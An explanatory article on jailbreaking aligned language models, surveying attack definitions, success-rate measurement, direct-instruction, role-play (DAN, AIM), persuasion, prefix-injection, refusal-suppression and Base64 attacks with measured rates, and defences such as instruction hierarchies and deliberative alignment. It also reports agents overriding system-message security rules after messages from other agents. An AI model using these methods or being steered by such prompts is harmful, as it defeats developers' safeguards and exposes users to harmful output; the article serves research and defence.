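# Jailbreaking aligned language models: direct instructions, universal attacks, low-resource languages, fine-tuning and the manipulation of AI judges

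## What a jailbreak is and how its success is counted

A jailbreak is an input to an AI language model, or a change to the model itself, that makes the model do something its developers trained it to refuse. The word comes from operating systems, where it means an exploit that gains privileges the maker withheld. Users were sharing jailbreaks for ChatGPT on social media soon after OpenAI released it in late 2022, and researchers have been building, explaining and counting them since.

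Developers first pretrain a neural network on a vast quantity of text, mostly from the internet, to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). The resulting model can continue almost any text, including harmful text, but it does not reliably answer questions or decline them. In instruction tuning, the developer teaches it to answer by training it further on a much smaller set of good answers to requests. In the next stage, training from human feedback, people compare pairs of replies, a second model learns to predict which reply they prefer, and reinforcement learning then pushes the language model towards replies that score well on that prediction. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), describes this sequence in its taxonomy of attacks on AI, using OpenAI's InstructGPT as the example. Developers now also use feedback from AI models, and they train reasoning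 models to write out a long chain of thought before replying, which according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) helps the models follow the company's safety policies.

An aligned model is one that has gone through these later stages and follows instructions but refuses harmful requests. Training makes the model likely to refuse certain requests, but it does not necessarily remove the information needed to answer them, so NIST describes attackers as trying to recover or re-enable capabilities that the later training curbed. Companies often put separate filters around the model. OpenAI ran its jailbreak tests of GPT-6 Astra without its production safeguards, so the scores measure the model alone, not the product customers use.

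### Jailbreaks, adversarial examples and prompt injections

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) starts from a prompt P that asks for something safety training taught the model to avoid, such as which tools one needs to cut down a stop sign. The attacker submits a modified prompt P′, and the attack succeeds if the model gives an on-topic answer to P. The paper classifies each outcome as a refusal, an on-topic answer or "unclear". A reply is unclear if the model failed to understand P′ or missed the point of P, for example by giving directions for making a bath bomb when the request concerned a bomb. An on-topic answer full of mistakes still counts as a success, because Wei and colleagues wanted to know whether an attacker could get past the refusal, not how much damage the answer could do.

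Their attacker types into a chat window. He cannot see the model's internals, edit earlier messages or change the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before the conversation. The word "jailbreak" is now also used for attacks that change the model, such as training the refusals out of it while leaving the prompt P unchanged. NIST calls this "fine-tuning circumvention" and keeps "jailbreak" for prompts. In the broader sense, both methods are jailbreaks because both get an aligned model to answer what it used to refuse.

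Jailbreaks are related to adversarial examples, an older kind of attack in which the attacker alters a picture so slightly that a person may notice nothing, but an image classifier labels it wrongly. That attacker wants an error, but a jailbreaker, as Wei and colleagues point out, wants the model to use an ability it has. They add that people can usually read and understand a jailbreak, and that one template often works for many requests, while much of the earlier literature tailors the alteration to each input. However, some jailbreaks are near-gibberish strings that a computer finds by much the same kind of search that researchers first used against classifiers.

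Prompt injection is harder to distinguish from jailbreaking. An application built on a language model typically gives the model several texts at once: the developer's system prompt, the user's message, and data such as web pages, emails or documents. The model receives all of them through the same channel, so it cannot reliably distinguish instructions from data. A prompt injection exploits this by hiding instructions in text that the model was only supposed to process, such as a page it should summarize or an essay it should grade. Many authors call this *indirect* injection and use *direct* injection for cases where the user's own message overrides the developer's instructions.

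Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, a taxonomy of prompt injections, define a jailbreak by its goal and target, as an attack on the model's safety training to get forbidden content. They define an injection by how it works, which is by overriding somebody's instructions. Many attacks are both, but either can occur without the other. A customer who gets a shop's support bot to recommend a competitor has injected a prompt but not jailbroken the model, because no safety training forbids recommending competitors. If a trick gets forbidden content from a model with no system prompt, it is only a jailbreak, since there were no instructions to override.

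Other papers define "jailbreak" differently. Rao, Vashistha and colleagues (2023), in *Tricking LLMs into Disobedience*, use "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" interchangeably for any malicious text meant to pull a model away from its developer's intent. In their example, a developer has told a model to translate English into Spanish, and a user enters an English sentence asking for the word "Hello" in Hindi. If the model produces Hindi instead of translating the sentence, they count a jailbreak. Wei and colleagues would not, because nobody trained the model to refuse Hindi. Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*, written for the industry consortium MLCommons, define a jailbreak as a prompt injection that aims to evade a safety policy. This definition suits most commercial chatbots, which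 have a system prompt, but fits poorly with a bare model, which has none.

The programmer Simon Willison complained in a blog post that people confuse jailbreaking with prompt injection (Willison, 2024), and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) still describes the two as often conflated. The distinction matters mainly because the attacker in a jailbreak is typically the user, while the attacker in an indirect injection is a third party and the user may well be the victim. A defence that watches users for bad intentions will therefore miss an indirect injection.

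### What the attacker controls

Attacks also differ in what the attacker can access. Four kinds of access matter here, and NIST has a term that roughly fits each.

| The attacker controls | What the attacker does | NIST's term |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt | Rewords, encodes, translates or adds to a harmful request | Query access |
| The fine-tuning data | Sends training examples to a company's fine-tuning service, which adapts a model to them | Model control |
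| The model's weights | Downloads a model and retrains it or edits it directly | Model control |
| The text an AI judge reads | Plants instructions or misleading wording in material that a model will grade | Resource control (the nearest match) |

Weights are the numbers inside a neural network that training adjusts. NIST groups fine-tuning services with downloadable weights because both let an outsider change those numbers. But a defender has more control over a fine-tuning service. The company running it receives the training examples and keeps the finished model on its own machines, so it can screen the examples and test the result. The company can't do either when outsiders download the weights and fine-tune the model themselves.

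Access to one model's weights can also help an attacker jailbreak other models. The attacker can use the weights to calculate which changes to a prompt make a compliant answer more likely, then try the resulting prompt on a closed model that accepts only text input. Success on a model other than the one the attack was developed on is called transfer. NIST also lists control over some of the original training data as an attacker capability. This would let an attacker plant a trigger word that later makes the model give harmful answers of every kind.

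The last row of the table differs from the others because an attack can succeed without the model producing anything dangerous. When a model grades essays or compares two chatbots, a successful attack makes it give a wrong score, which harms whoever relies on that score.

### Attack success rate

The standard measure of a jailbreak is its attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which the attack gets a harmful answer, as decided by a stated judge. Wei and colleagues tested their strongest single attack on the spring 2023 version of GPT-4 with 32 requests and judged the replies by hand. Thirty were on-topic answers, one was a refusal and one was unclear. The success rate is 30 divided by 32, or 0.9375, which they report as 0.94. When they sent the same requests unmodified, GPT-4 answered one of the 32, a rate of 0.03, so the attack accounts for nearly all of the 0.94. With so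 few requests, each one changes the rate by about three percentage points.

The name "attack success rate" is slightly misleading. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) observe in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the rate counts goals met, not attacks that worked. Suppose an attacker gets five tries at each of the 32 requests, and 30 of the requests yield a harmful answer on at least one try. The rate is 0.94, even if most of the 160 tries failed. Some developers instead report the share of cases in which the model resisted the attack, so a high number can be good or bad depending on the table.

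Any such rate depends on which requests the testers chose, how many attempts they allowed and who judged the replies.

Some requests used to test jailbreaks are not harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 requests that Chu and colleagues had written for a large comparison of jailbreaks, ten for each of 16 categories of forbidden use. Models answered many of them without any attack, at rates from 0.31 for Llama 2 7B Chat, a small open-weight model from Meta, to 0.52 for Vicuna 7B, another small model. One request in the adult-content category asked for an explanation of how adult websites charge for subscriptions. Of the ten requests on political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues found that answering one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, answering seven was borderline and answering two was plainly allowed. A high success rate on such a set is weak evidence about safety.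 Wei and colleagues guarded against this problem by starting from requests that OpenAI and Anthropic had marked as unsafe in their own testing.

The number of attempts matters because a model's replies vary. Most systems pick each token partly at random, and a setting called temperature governs how much. If a request has a fixed chance p of getting a harmful answer on each independent try, the chance of at least one success in K tries is

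1 − (1 − p)^K.

With p at 1%, that comes to about 60% after 90 tries and 98% after 392. The 392 comes from a 2023 study of Llama 2 13B Chat, in which Huang and colleagues reported a success rate of 0.89 for their own method, which varies the sampling settings, and 0.31 for a rival that searches for an adversarial suffix. Chouldechova and colleagues found that the first method had drawn 392 replies per request and needed only one to succeed, while the rival drew only one reply, so the comparison can't show which attack is better.

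They then sent Chu's 160 requests, unaltered, to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each at a high temperature, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The best of the 17 jailbreaks in the original comparison had scored 0.88 on that model, also with about 50 attempts. The judges were not identical, so the two figures are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that a sophisticated attack may add little to simply repeating the request. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, found a similar effect at an ordinary temperature with a stricter judge. Llama 2 7B gave a harmful answer to none of 50 plain requests when asked once, and to half of them when asked 100 times. When the researchers read the replies informally themselves, they put the second figure nearer 42%.

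The formula can mislead because requests are not all equally hard. An average success chance of 1% per try could mean that every request has a 1% chance, in which case almost all of them succeed within 392 tries. It could also mean that one request in a hundred always works and the rest never do, in which case extra tries don't help the attacker. The single-try rate is the same in both cases, so it is worth reporting how the success rate rises with the number of tries. OpenAI does something similar for GPT-6 Astra. An automated attacker gets n attempts, and the model passes only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all of them.

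Wei and colleagues labelled the models' replies by hand, which is slow, and most later work automates the labelling. An AI judge is a language model that scores or compares the outputs of other models. A safety judge decides whether a reply is harmful, and may be an AI judge or a smaller classifier trained for the task.

OpenAI, for example, used language models to grade whether GPT-5's replies broke its content policies. A cruder method, common in early jailbreak papers, counts an attack as successful if the reply contains no stock refusal phrases. The measured success rate can depend heavily on the method. For the same translation attack, Nguyen and colleagues got a success rate of 96.0% with phrase matching and 2.7% with an AI judge that also assessed whether the reply was specific and convincing.

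Part of that gap arises because some judges check whether the model refused, while others check whether it gave harmful help. A garbled or irrelevant reply does neither, so it counts as a successful jailbreak under the first test but not the second. The distinction has grown more important as developers have moved away from flat refusals. The main safety score in OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card is a "safe completion" rate, the rate at which the model's reply and actions stay within policy, so a model can pass by helping with only the harmless part of a request.

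## Direct instructions: telling the model to drop its rules

A direct instruction attack tells the model to ignore its earlier instructions or rules and do something else. Anyone who can type a prompt can try it, and it was among the first attacks on language models that researchers measured. In *Ignore Previous Prompt*, Perez and Ribeiro (2022) attacked 35 prompts for small applications, taken from OpenAI's examples page and run on GPT-3, then the most widely deployed language model. Each attack combined an order to disregard the earlier text with a new task, usually after a row of separator characters. The new task was either to print a string of the attacker's choosing ("goal hijacking") or to reveal the developer's prompt, which may contain business rules or other proprietary material ("prompt leaking").

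On text-davinci-002, the most capable model Perez and Ribeiro tested, goal hijacking worked 58.6% of the time with a hostile target sentence, and the best prompt-leaking attack worked 23.6% of the time. The hijacking rate fell to 43.6% without separators and rose to 70% with a harmless target sentence. An outright request to print the prompt worked 2.9% of the time, far less often than one disguised as a spelling check. The smallest model, text-ada-001, printed the attacker's string in 13.8% of cases. Perez and Ribeiro concluded that more capable models were more vulnerable, which is plausible, since a model that follows instructions better will also follow an attacker's instructions better.

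Rao and colleagues describe the situation in a short formula. A developer writes a prompt p for a task T, a user adds an input x, and the model M produces the aligned output

y_T = M(p.x),

where the dot means that the two texts are joined end to end. An attacker submits a malicious input x_m instead and gets an output that serves some other task. The dot is the weak point, because it gives the developer's words no special standing. In their translation example, y_T is the user's whole sentence in Spanish, and a Hindi reply counts as misaligned even if it translates the word wrongly.

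### Five levels of attack

Rao and colleagues sort attacks by the level of language they exploit, borrowing the names loosely from linguistics.

| Level | What the attacker manipulates | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Orthographic | Script or encoding | A request written in a simple cipher |
| Lexical | Particular words or strings | A suffix found by computer search |
| Morpho-syntactic | The structure of the text | An unfinished sentence for the model to complete |
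| Semantic | Meaning | A direct instruction, or examples with wrong labels |
| Pragmatic | Context and social use of language | Role-play, pleading, one task disguised as another |

A single attack can work on several levels. Attackers can also use the same technique for different aims, whether to leak information, produce forbidden content or merely stop an application from doing its job.

To compare techniques, the researchers wrote 55 attacks on four tasks: translation, summarization, code generation and hate speech classification. They combined 37 of the attacks with 100 ordinary inputs each to make 3,700 prompts, which they ran on nine models from 2023 or earlier. The table shows the percentage of prompts that got the attacker what he wanted, as measured by an automatic test on a subset of about 2,400 prompts.

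| Technique | GPT-3.5 Turbo | text-davinci-002 | OPT-175B | FLAN-T5-XXL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct instruction | 57 | 42 | 49 | 28 |
| Role-play | Over 99 | 50 | 51 | 40 |
| Unfinished text | 50 | 0 | 47 | 0 |
| Encoded text | 33 | 17 | 40 | 13 |
| Misleading examples | 50 | 50 | 53 | 50 |
| Disguised task | Under 1 | 0 | 1 | 15 |

These figures are rough because the test checked only for the attacker's string, a five-word overlap with the developer's prompt, or an empty reply, and it matched human labels on only 58% of 800 outputs. Many scores are close to 50%, probably because the subset contained very few distinct attacks of each type, each repeated with a hundred inputs. A separate evaluation with GPT-4 as judge also ranked role-play as the most effective technique, but the attacks, especially role-play, sometimes worked on GPT-4 while it was judging them.

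The rates based on human labels are lower and more informative. Annotators checked separately whether the model had strayed from its task and whether it had done what the attacker wanted. OPT-175B, an open model from Meta, strayed in 58% of cases, often because it just failed at the task, and did what the attacker wanted in only 11%. GPT-3.5 Turbo strayed in 34% and did what the attacker wanted in 18%.

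This distinction also helps explain an apparent conflict between the two studies. Rao and colleagues describe text-davinci-002 as fairly robust, though it was the most vulnerable model in the earlier experiments. But when they counted only whether the model printed the attacker's string, the success rate was 1% to 2% for the three smallest GPT-3 models, 47% for text-davinci-002 and 60% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. On that measure, both studies found the least capable models hard to hijack, presumably because they were bad at following any instructions.

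### Role-play, persuasion and gradual requests

A direct instruction tries to override the model's earlier instructions with a later one, and the attacker need not give a reason. Other plain-language attacks deceive the model by stating false facts that would make the request acceptable, or persuade it by changing the tone or social setting without changing the request. These terms describe what the attacker writes and do not imply that the model experiences anything like being fooled or charmed.

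The best-known role-play attack is "Do Anything Now", or DAN, which spread on the forum Reddit from late 2022. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, collected DAN and its many variants from the places where users shared them. Rao and colleagues describe the prompt as setting up a fictional scenario in which the model should respond differently from usual, with punishments for failing to comply. The prompt also lets the model give a "safe" answer alongside the "unlocked" one. DAN relies mostly on deception, through its fictional premise, but it also contains direct orders, and Rao and colleagues class it as a mixture of the two. Wei and colleagues would attribute its success to competing objectives, in which the model's training to follow instructions outweighs its training to refuse.

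*Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025), a study from the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, tested persuasion more systematically. It took seven principles of influence from the psychologist Robert Cialdini, one of the co-authors, and compared prompts with and without each principle. In the authority pair, the user claimed that either a famous AI developer or a man with no knowledge of AI had promised the model's help. Across 28,000 conversations, the researchers asked GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, either to insult the user or to explain how to make a restricted substance. Persuasion raised compliance from 33.3% to 72.0%.

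Insulting a user on request is hardly dangerous, and GPT-4o mini does not reason before it answers. Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026), in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, therefore ran a harder version on three reasoning models: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. Every request was for help making one of six regulated substances. The 126,000 conversations covered every combination of model, substance, seven persuasion principles and two prompt versions, with 500 conversations for each combination. Persuasion raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%.

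| Principle | GPT-4o mini, request for an insult: control → persuasion | Reasoning models, drug synthesis: control → persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | 32% → 72% | 25% → 35% |
| Commitment (a smaller request first) | 19% → 100% | 47% → 83% |
| Liking (praise) | 28% → 50% | 19% → 26% |
| Reciprocity (a favour first) | 12% → 23% | 24% → 31% |
| Scarcity (little time left) | 13% → 85% | 54% → 63% |
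| Social proof (others do it) | 90% → 96% | 57% → 76% |
| Unity (shared identity) | 2% → 47% | 23% → 45% |

The researchers picked substances for which, in a pilot, models neither always refused nor always complied, so the 35.3% is not a general rate at which these models help with drug synthesis. This selection makes an effect easier to detect, but the same prompts might achieve little where models refuse firmly. For the selected substances, the effect was in the expected direction for all 21 combinations of model and principle, and it was significant for 19 of them.

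Persuasion in the ordinary sense may not explain all of the effect. Appeals to authority and unity rely on claims about who is asking, which a real attacker would invent, so they are at least partly deception. Praise is closer to pure persuasion, and it added only seven points. The models' written reasoning sometimes identified it as flattery.

Commitment had the largest effect. It is a small multi-turn attack, which spreads a request over several messages. The user first asked about a related but less sensitive substance, got an answer, and then asked about the target. The user neither overruled an instruction nor lied. Meincke and colleagues suggest that models pick up the human habit of consistency from their training text, though they say they do not know exactly why persuasion works. A simpler explanation is that the first answer becomes part of the text the model is continuing, and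 a helpful reply about one chemical makes a helpful reply about a similar one more likely. The experiment can't separate the two explanations, because in the control condition the user asked about the target with no earlier exchange. The average gain from the other six principles is about 12 points, compared with 16 when commitment is included.

Multi-turn attacks are also hard to detect with a defence that examines one message at a time, because each message may look acceptable and only the sequence reveals the attack.

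### Ranking instructions by source

Developers responded to direct instructions by training models to treat some sources of text as more authoritative than others. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) compared the language models of the time to a computer on which every program, including a stranger's, runs with full administrator rights. The OpenAI researchers proposed ranking the system message first, then the user's message, then material that tools return, such as web pages. A model should still follow a lower-ranking instruction that fits with the higher ones. For example, a bot that a developer has set up as a car salesman should speak Spanish if the user asks, but it should ignore or refuse an order to sell a car for a dollar.

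Teaching this takes two kinds of training example. For compatible instructions, the researchers split a request, such as "write a 20-line poem in Spanish", into parts, placed the parts at different ranks, and trained the model to answer as if it had received the whole request at once. For conflicting instructions, they mostly trained the model to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranking text. They needed both kinds because a model trained only on conflicts could learn to ignore users altogether.

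On GPT-3.5 Turbo, the training improved resistance by up to 63% on the main tests and by up to 34% on kinds of attack left out of the training data. The training worked much better than a system message that explained the ranking.

Wallace and colleagues deliberately left jailbreaks out of the training data, yet the model's resistance to them rose by over 30%. The instruction hierarchy can't easily explain this gain, though they took it as a sign that the model had internalized the hierarchy. They note that a jailbreak often conflicts with no earlier instruction, and in this test they put the jailbreak text in the system message, which had the highest rank. The model may instead have learned to refuse text that resembles an attack. That would fit with the trained model doing worse than the baseline at answering harmless requests worded like jailbreaks.

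OpenAI has since added a rank for developers, between the system and the user. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define the full ranking with sets. Let B₀ be all possible replies and Cᵢ the replies that satisfy the source at rank i. Working down from the top,

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if any reply satisfies both, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise.

Suppose the system message forbids revealing a PIN. B₁ is then the set of all replies that don't contain the PIN. If the user asks for a poem, the allowed replies narrow to poems without the PIN. But no reply can satisfy both the system message and a request for the PIN, so that request is ignored and every reply in B₁ remains allowed.

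To train GPT-5-Mini on this rule, the researchers built simple tasks that a short program can grade, such as keeping a password secret or including a certain word. During training, a second model wrote attacks, tested them on the current version of GPT-5-Mini and revised them when they failed. Some tasks penalized needless refusals, such as when the password was not confidential. Average robustness over 16 benchmarks rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Robustness on multi-turn conversations in which users contradicted developers rose from 83% to 95%.

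Guo and colleagues also paid 127 people to attack the models. Those who succeeded at a task shared a bounty, usually $510. The participants broke the original model on 36.2% of their tasks and the retrained one on 11.7%, even though they made more attempts per task against the retrained model (about 52, versus 33). When a second copy of the retrained model checked each reply, success fell to 7.1%. The retrained model did slightly worse on measures of chat quality and user preference. It also remained vulnerable, since an attacking model trained against a frozen copy of it kept getting better at breaking it.

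A ranking of instructions can help against ordinary jailbreaks if the developer writes a safety policy into the system message and that policy covers the harmful request, because the request then conflicts with a higher-ranked instruction. With such a policy in place, the rate of unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6% before the training to 0.7% after it.

### Plain instructions against models of 2025 and 2026

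Direct instructions now usually fail against the better models. In *IH-Benchmark*, McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026) tested 32 model configurations for the security firm HiddenLayer. In one set of tests, the system message set a rule, such as a ban on a word or topic, and the user asked the model outright to break it. The models kept to the rule 85.8% of the time on average, ranging from 52.1% for Qwen 3 235B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, to 99.2% for OpenAI's GPT 5.4. Indirect requests, which lead to a violation without mentioning the rule, were slightly more effective, and the models kept to the rule 83.1% of the time. The gap was larger for xAI's Grok 4.20, which kept to the rule 96.3% of the time under direct requests and 86.3% under indirect ones.

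Developers can improve these numbers by adding a few clauses to the system message. McCauley and colleagues tested this on a matched set of direct requests. The added clauses, including one telling the model to ignore override attempts, raised average compliance with the rule from 78.3% to 93.2%.

Instructions hidden in tool results were harder to resist. Models ignored them 69.6% of the time on average. Qwen 3 235B ignored only 5.4% of them, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 ignored them all. Most of the benchmark's requests were harmless and came in a single user message, so the results measure how well models follow the ranking, not whether they refuse dangerous requests or resist multi-turn attacks.

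Small open models still confuse the two roles in cases similar to the 2023 translation example. In *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts*, Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues (2026) put one text-processing instruction in the system message and another in the user's message, each to be applied to the text of the other message. For example, the system message might contain an instruction to put the user's text inside a pair of tags, and the user's message an instruction to swap upper and lower case in the system's text. The model should treat the user's instruction as text and put it inside the tags. Training on 9,544 such pairs raised performance under conflict, relative to performance without conflict, by an average of 34.3 percentage points for Qwen3.5-9B and 19.4 for Gemma4-12B across four other benchmarks. They did not test attacks tailored to the retrained models.

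A model can fail to respect the ranking even when its internal activations reflect the conflict. *How Language Models Choose Sides*, a 2026 study of eight models, found that some favoured the system, some favoured the user, and some showed no effect of where an instruction appeared. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, usually followed the user, but the researchers could predict from its activations which instruction it would follow. They raised its compliance with the system message from 13% to 53% by adjusting those activations, though they tried this on only one model and four kinds of conflict, all about style and format.

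The ranking matters more as models work in groups and exchange messages. According to Chen and colleagues, it failed when OpenAI agents being evaluated compromised parts of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Some of the agents had treated messages from other agents as permission to override the security rules in their system messages.

Models sometimes comply with harmful requests without any attack. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues directly asked models to persuade users of harmful positions on topics such as radicalization. Recent GPT and Claude models almost never complied, but Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly every request.

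## Why safety training fails: the 2023 tests of GPT-4 and Claude v1.3

Ranking instructions by source helps when a user contradicts a developer, but many jailbreaks involve no such conflict. Wei and colleagues proposed two explanations for why these jailbreaks work, and researchers still use them to classify attacks. The first is competing objectives, where a model's training to follow instructions or continue text outweighs its training to refuse. The second is mismatched generalization, where a model's abilities extend to inputs that its safety training doesn't cover. They used both ideas to design attacks, which they tested in April and May 2023 on GPT-4 and on Claude v1.3, then Anthropic's leading model.

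### Competing objectives

Each token a language model generates depends on all the text before it, including the model's own output. Safety training makes a refusal the most likely way to begin a reply to a harmful request. In an attack called prefix injection, the user adds an instruction to begin the reply with a cheerful phrase of agreement.

The instruction to begin with an enthusiastic yes is harmless by itself, and developers penalize models in training for refusing harmless instructions, so the model tends to comply. In the pretraining text, a refusal almost never follows such an opening, so the most likely continuation is an answer. Later studies of models' internals locate much of the effect of safety training in the first few words of a reply, and a model that follows the instruction has already gotten past them.

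In refusal suppression, the user forbids apologies, disclaimers and the words that refusals typically contain. If the model obeys, it is less likely to produce the tokens that normally start a refusal and more likely to begin some other way. Once it has started to answer, it is much more likely to continue than to reverse abruptly. A ban on long words can have a similar effect, because models learn to refuse in formal, professional prose.

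### Mismatched generalization

Developers pretrain a model on far more varied text than they use for safety training, so it picks up abilities that safety training doesn't cover. Wei and colleagues' main example is Base64, a standard way of writing any data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. Pretraining probably included enough Base64 from the internet for GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 to follow instructions written in it, but their safety training probably included no Base64 requests. The models can therefore answer a harmful request in Base64 because it doesn't resemble anything they learned to refuse.

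An attacker can disguise a request in many other ways, such as using a cipher, translating it, splitting sensitive words into pieces, burying it among unrelated tasks or asking for the answer in an unusual format. These methods only work if the model understands the disguised request, and the disguise can make the answer worse. *Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025) found that many attacks using ciphers or rare languages produced less useful answers than their low refusal rates suggested.

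### The experiment

The 32 requests were all 16 harmful examples in OpenAI's report on GPT-4 and 16 that Wei and colleagues adapted from Anthropic's red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. It was hard to get the models to comply with these requests because the developers had used similar examples to improve their models' safety.

GPT-4 wrote 500 harmful requests for a second set. The researchers removed near-duplicates and any that either model answered without an attack, which left 317. They did not look at this set until they had collected the data, so they could not tune their attacks to it. In all, they labelled about 5,500 replies.

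The researchers ran the models at temperature 0, which removes the randomness, so each attack got one try per request and could not succeed by chance. The strongest attacks worked about as well on GPT-4 at temperature 1. They also applied every attack to one harmless question about unicorns to see whether the model could still answer it.

The table gives success rates on the 32 requests for a selection of the 30 methods.

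| Attack | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Forced agreeable opening | 0.22 | 0.00 |
| Forced neutral opening ("Hello!") | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Ban on refusal phrases | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| The same rules, inverted | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Base64 request and Base64 reply | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| Base64 request only | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| Base64 reply only | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| AIM, a popular role-play prompt | 0.75 | 0.00 |
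| Agreeable opening + ban + Base64 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| The same + rules on style | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| The same + website format | 0.94 | 0.81 |

Most single techniques failed on most requests, but combinations usually worked. For each of the 32 requests, at least one attack succeeded on each model. The largest combination did about as well on the 317 unseen requests as on these 32, succeeding on 93% of them with GPT-4 and 87% with Claude.

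AIM, which users had voted one of the best prompts on a jailbreak-sharing website, asks the model to play an immoral character. There is evidence that Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse harmful role-play, which would explain AIM's score of 0.00 against Claude. But Claude also refused the harmless unicorn question inside the AIM prompt, so it was probably reacting to the format rather than to any harm in the request. The training did not protect Claude from the combined attacks.

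The variants with one element changed are the best evidence for the proposed mechanisms. Reversing the rules about refusal phrases, so that they encouraged apologies and disclaimers, cut GPT-4's harmful answers from eight to none. The prompt was just as long and odd as before, so the content of the rules must matter. Replacing the agreeable opening with "Hello!" cut the number from seven to two, compared with one when no attack was used. This also fits the theory, though with only 32 requests a drop of that size could be chance.

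Wei and colleagues' main example of mismatched generalization, the Base64 attack, seems to depend partly on competing objectives too. GPT-4 answered three requests when only the request was in Base64, two when only the reply was, and 11 when both were. If the attack worked only because safety training had never covered encoded requests, encoding the reply should make little difference. The researchers infer that the part of the reply already written influences whether the model refuses, which is also what a forced opening exploits.

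The combinations are not necessarily more than the sum of their parts. If the agreeable opening, the ban and Base64 each defeated GPT-4's refusals independently at their own rates, together they would succeed on

1 − (1 − 0.22)(1 − 0.25)(1 − 0.34) ≈ 0.61

of the requests, slightly more than the 0.56 observed. For Claude the same sum gives just under 0.5, and the observed rate was 0.66, so there the techniques may have reinforced one another.

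### The argument that scale is not enough

Wei and colleagues concluded that making models larger would fix neither weakness. Their argument about competing objectives starts from what OpenAI's InstructGPT, on which they say GPT-4 is based, learned to maximize. In simplified form this is

reward − β × (drift from the earlier model) + γ × (accuracy in predicting pretraining text),

where β and γ set the weight of each term. Only the reward depends on what people think of a reply, including whether it is safe. The other two terms keep the model close to what it was before. The argument then runs as follows:

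1. Safety training optimizes all these terms together, so it trades safety off against the others.
2. The trade-off is part of the objective and remains however large the model or the dataset.
3. An attacker can look for prompts on which the other terms win.

*Jailbroken* also reports that the same principles of attack worked on GPT-3 and GPT-4, even if the specific prompts had to change. It argues that a full solution may require building human values into pretraining.

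The argument is weak at its third step. An objective with several terms can produce a model that refuses almost every harmful request, if the penalty for harmful answers is large enough and training covers enough attacks. The argument shows that scale does not guarantee safety, but it does not rule out that scale can help.

The argument about mismatched generalization is that larger models acquire more abilities, but safety training protects only the inputs to which it generalizes, and scale alone does not make it generalize as widely as the abilities do. Each new ability may therefore open a new route for attack. The results for GPT-3.5 Turbo are some evidence for this. Its replies to Base64 requests were unclear 91% of the time because it could not read them, and the largest combination of attacks succeeded on only 3% of requests. GPT-4 could read Base64, which made it vulnerable to both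 Base64 requests and the combination. However, AIM succeeded more often on GPT-3.5 Turbo (97%) than on GPT-4 (75%). The two models also differed in how much safety training they had received, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of size.

Wei and colleagues conclude from this that safety mechanisms should be as sophisticated as the model they protect, which they call "safety-capability parity". If a filter is less capable than the model, there will be messages that only the model can read, and the filter can't tell whether they are harmful. Attackers will look for such messages, and the model can help them. When asked to disguise a prompt so that it could still recover the meaning, Claude v1.3 sometimes chose Base64 without being told about it.

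A weak filter can get around the parity requirement by blocking everything it can't read, but it will also block harmless encoded text. Parity is necessary only for a safeguard that has to tell harmful and harmless messages apart.

Later studies mostly agree that a model's size alone is a poor predictor of how well it resists attacks. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) found that, without explicit safety training, larger models were not consistently harder to attack. When developers trained models on attacks, the larger ones learned from fewer examples. Attackers were still gaining faster than defenders, but the trends suggested that this might eventually reverse. Among small models, *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (2025) found almost no correlation between size and average attack success (0.11), though the larger ones were more vulnerable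 to two attacks written in meaningful language. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) found that larger models tended to be safer, but it covered only seven models and the trend was not statistically significant.

The claim that new abilities create new ways to jailbreak a model has held up better. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 could decode several ciphers that the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 could not. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) excluded Llama 3.1 8B from a Base64 test because the model couldn't decode the requests.

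### Reasoning about safety rules before answering

The most direct response to the parity argument is to make the model its own safeguard. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how the company did this for its first reasoning models:

1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, with no safety data.
2. It puts the relevant safety rules into the system prompt and collects the model's reasoning and replies, keeping the good ones.
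3. It deletes the rules from the prompts and trains the model on what remains, so that the model learns to recall the rules unaided.
4. It applies reinforcement learning, in which a second model with access to the rules scores the replies.

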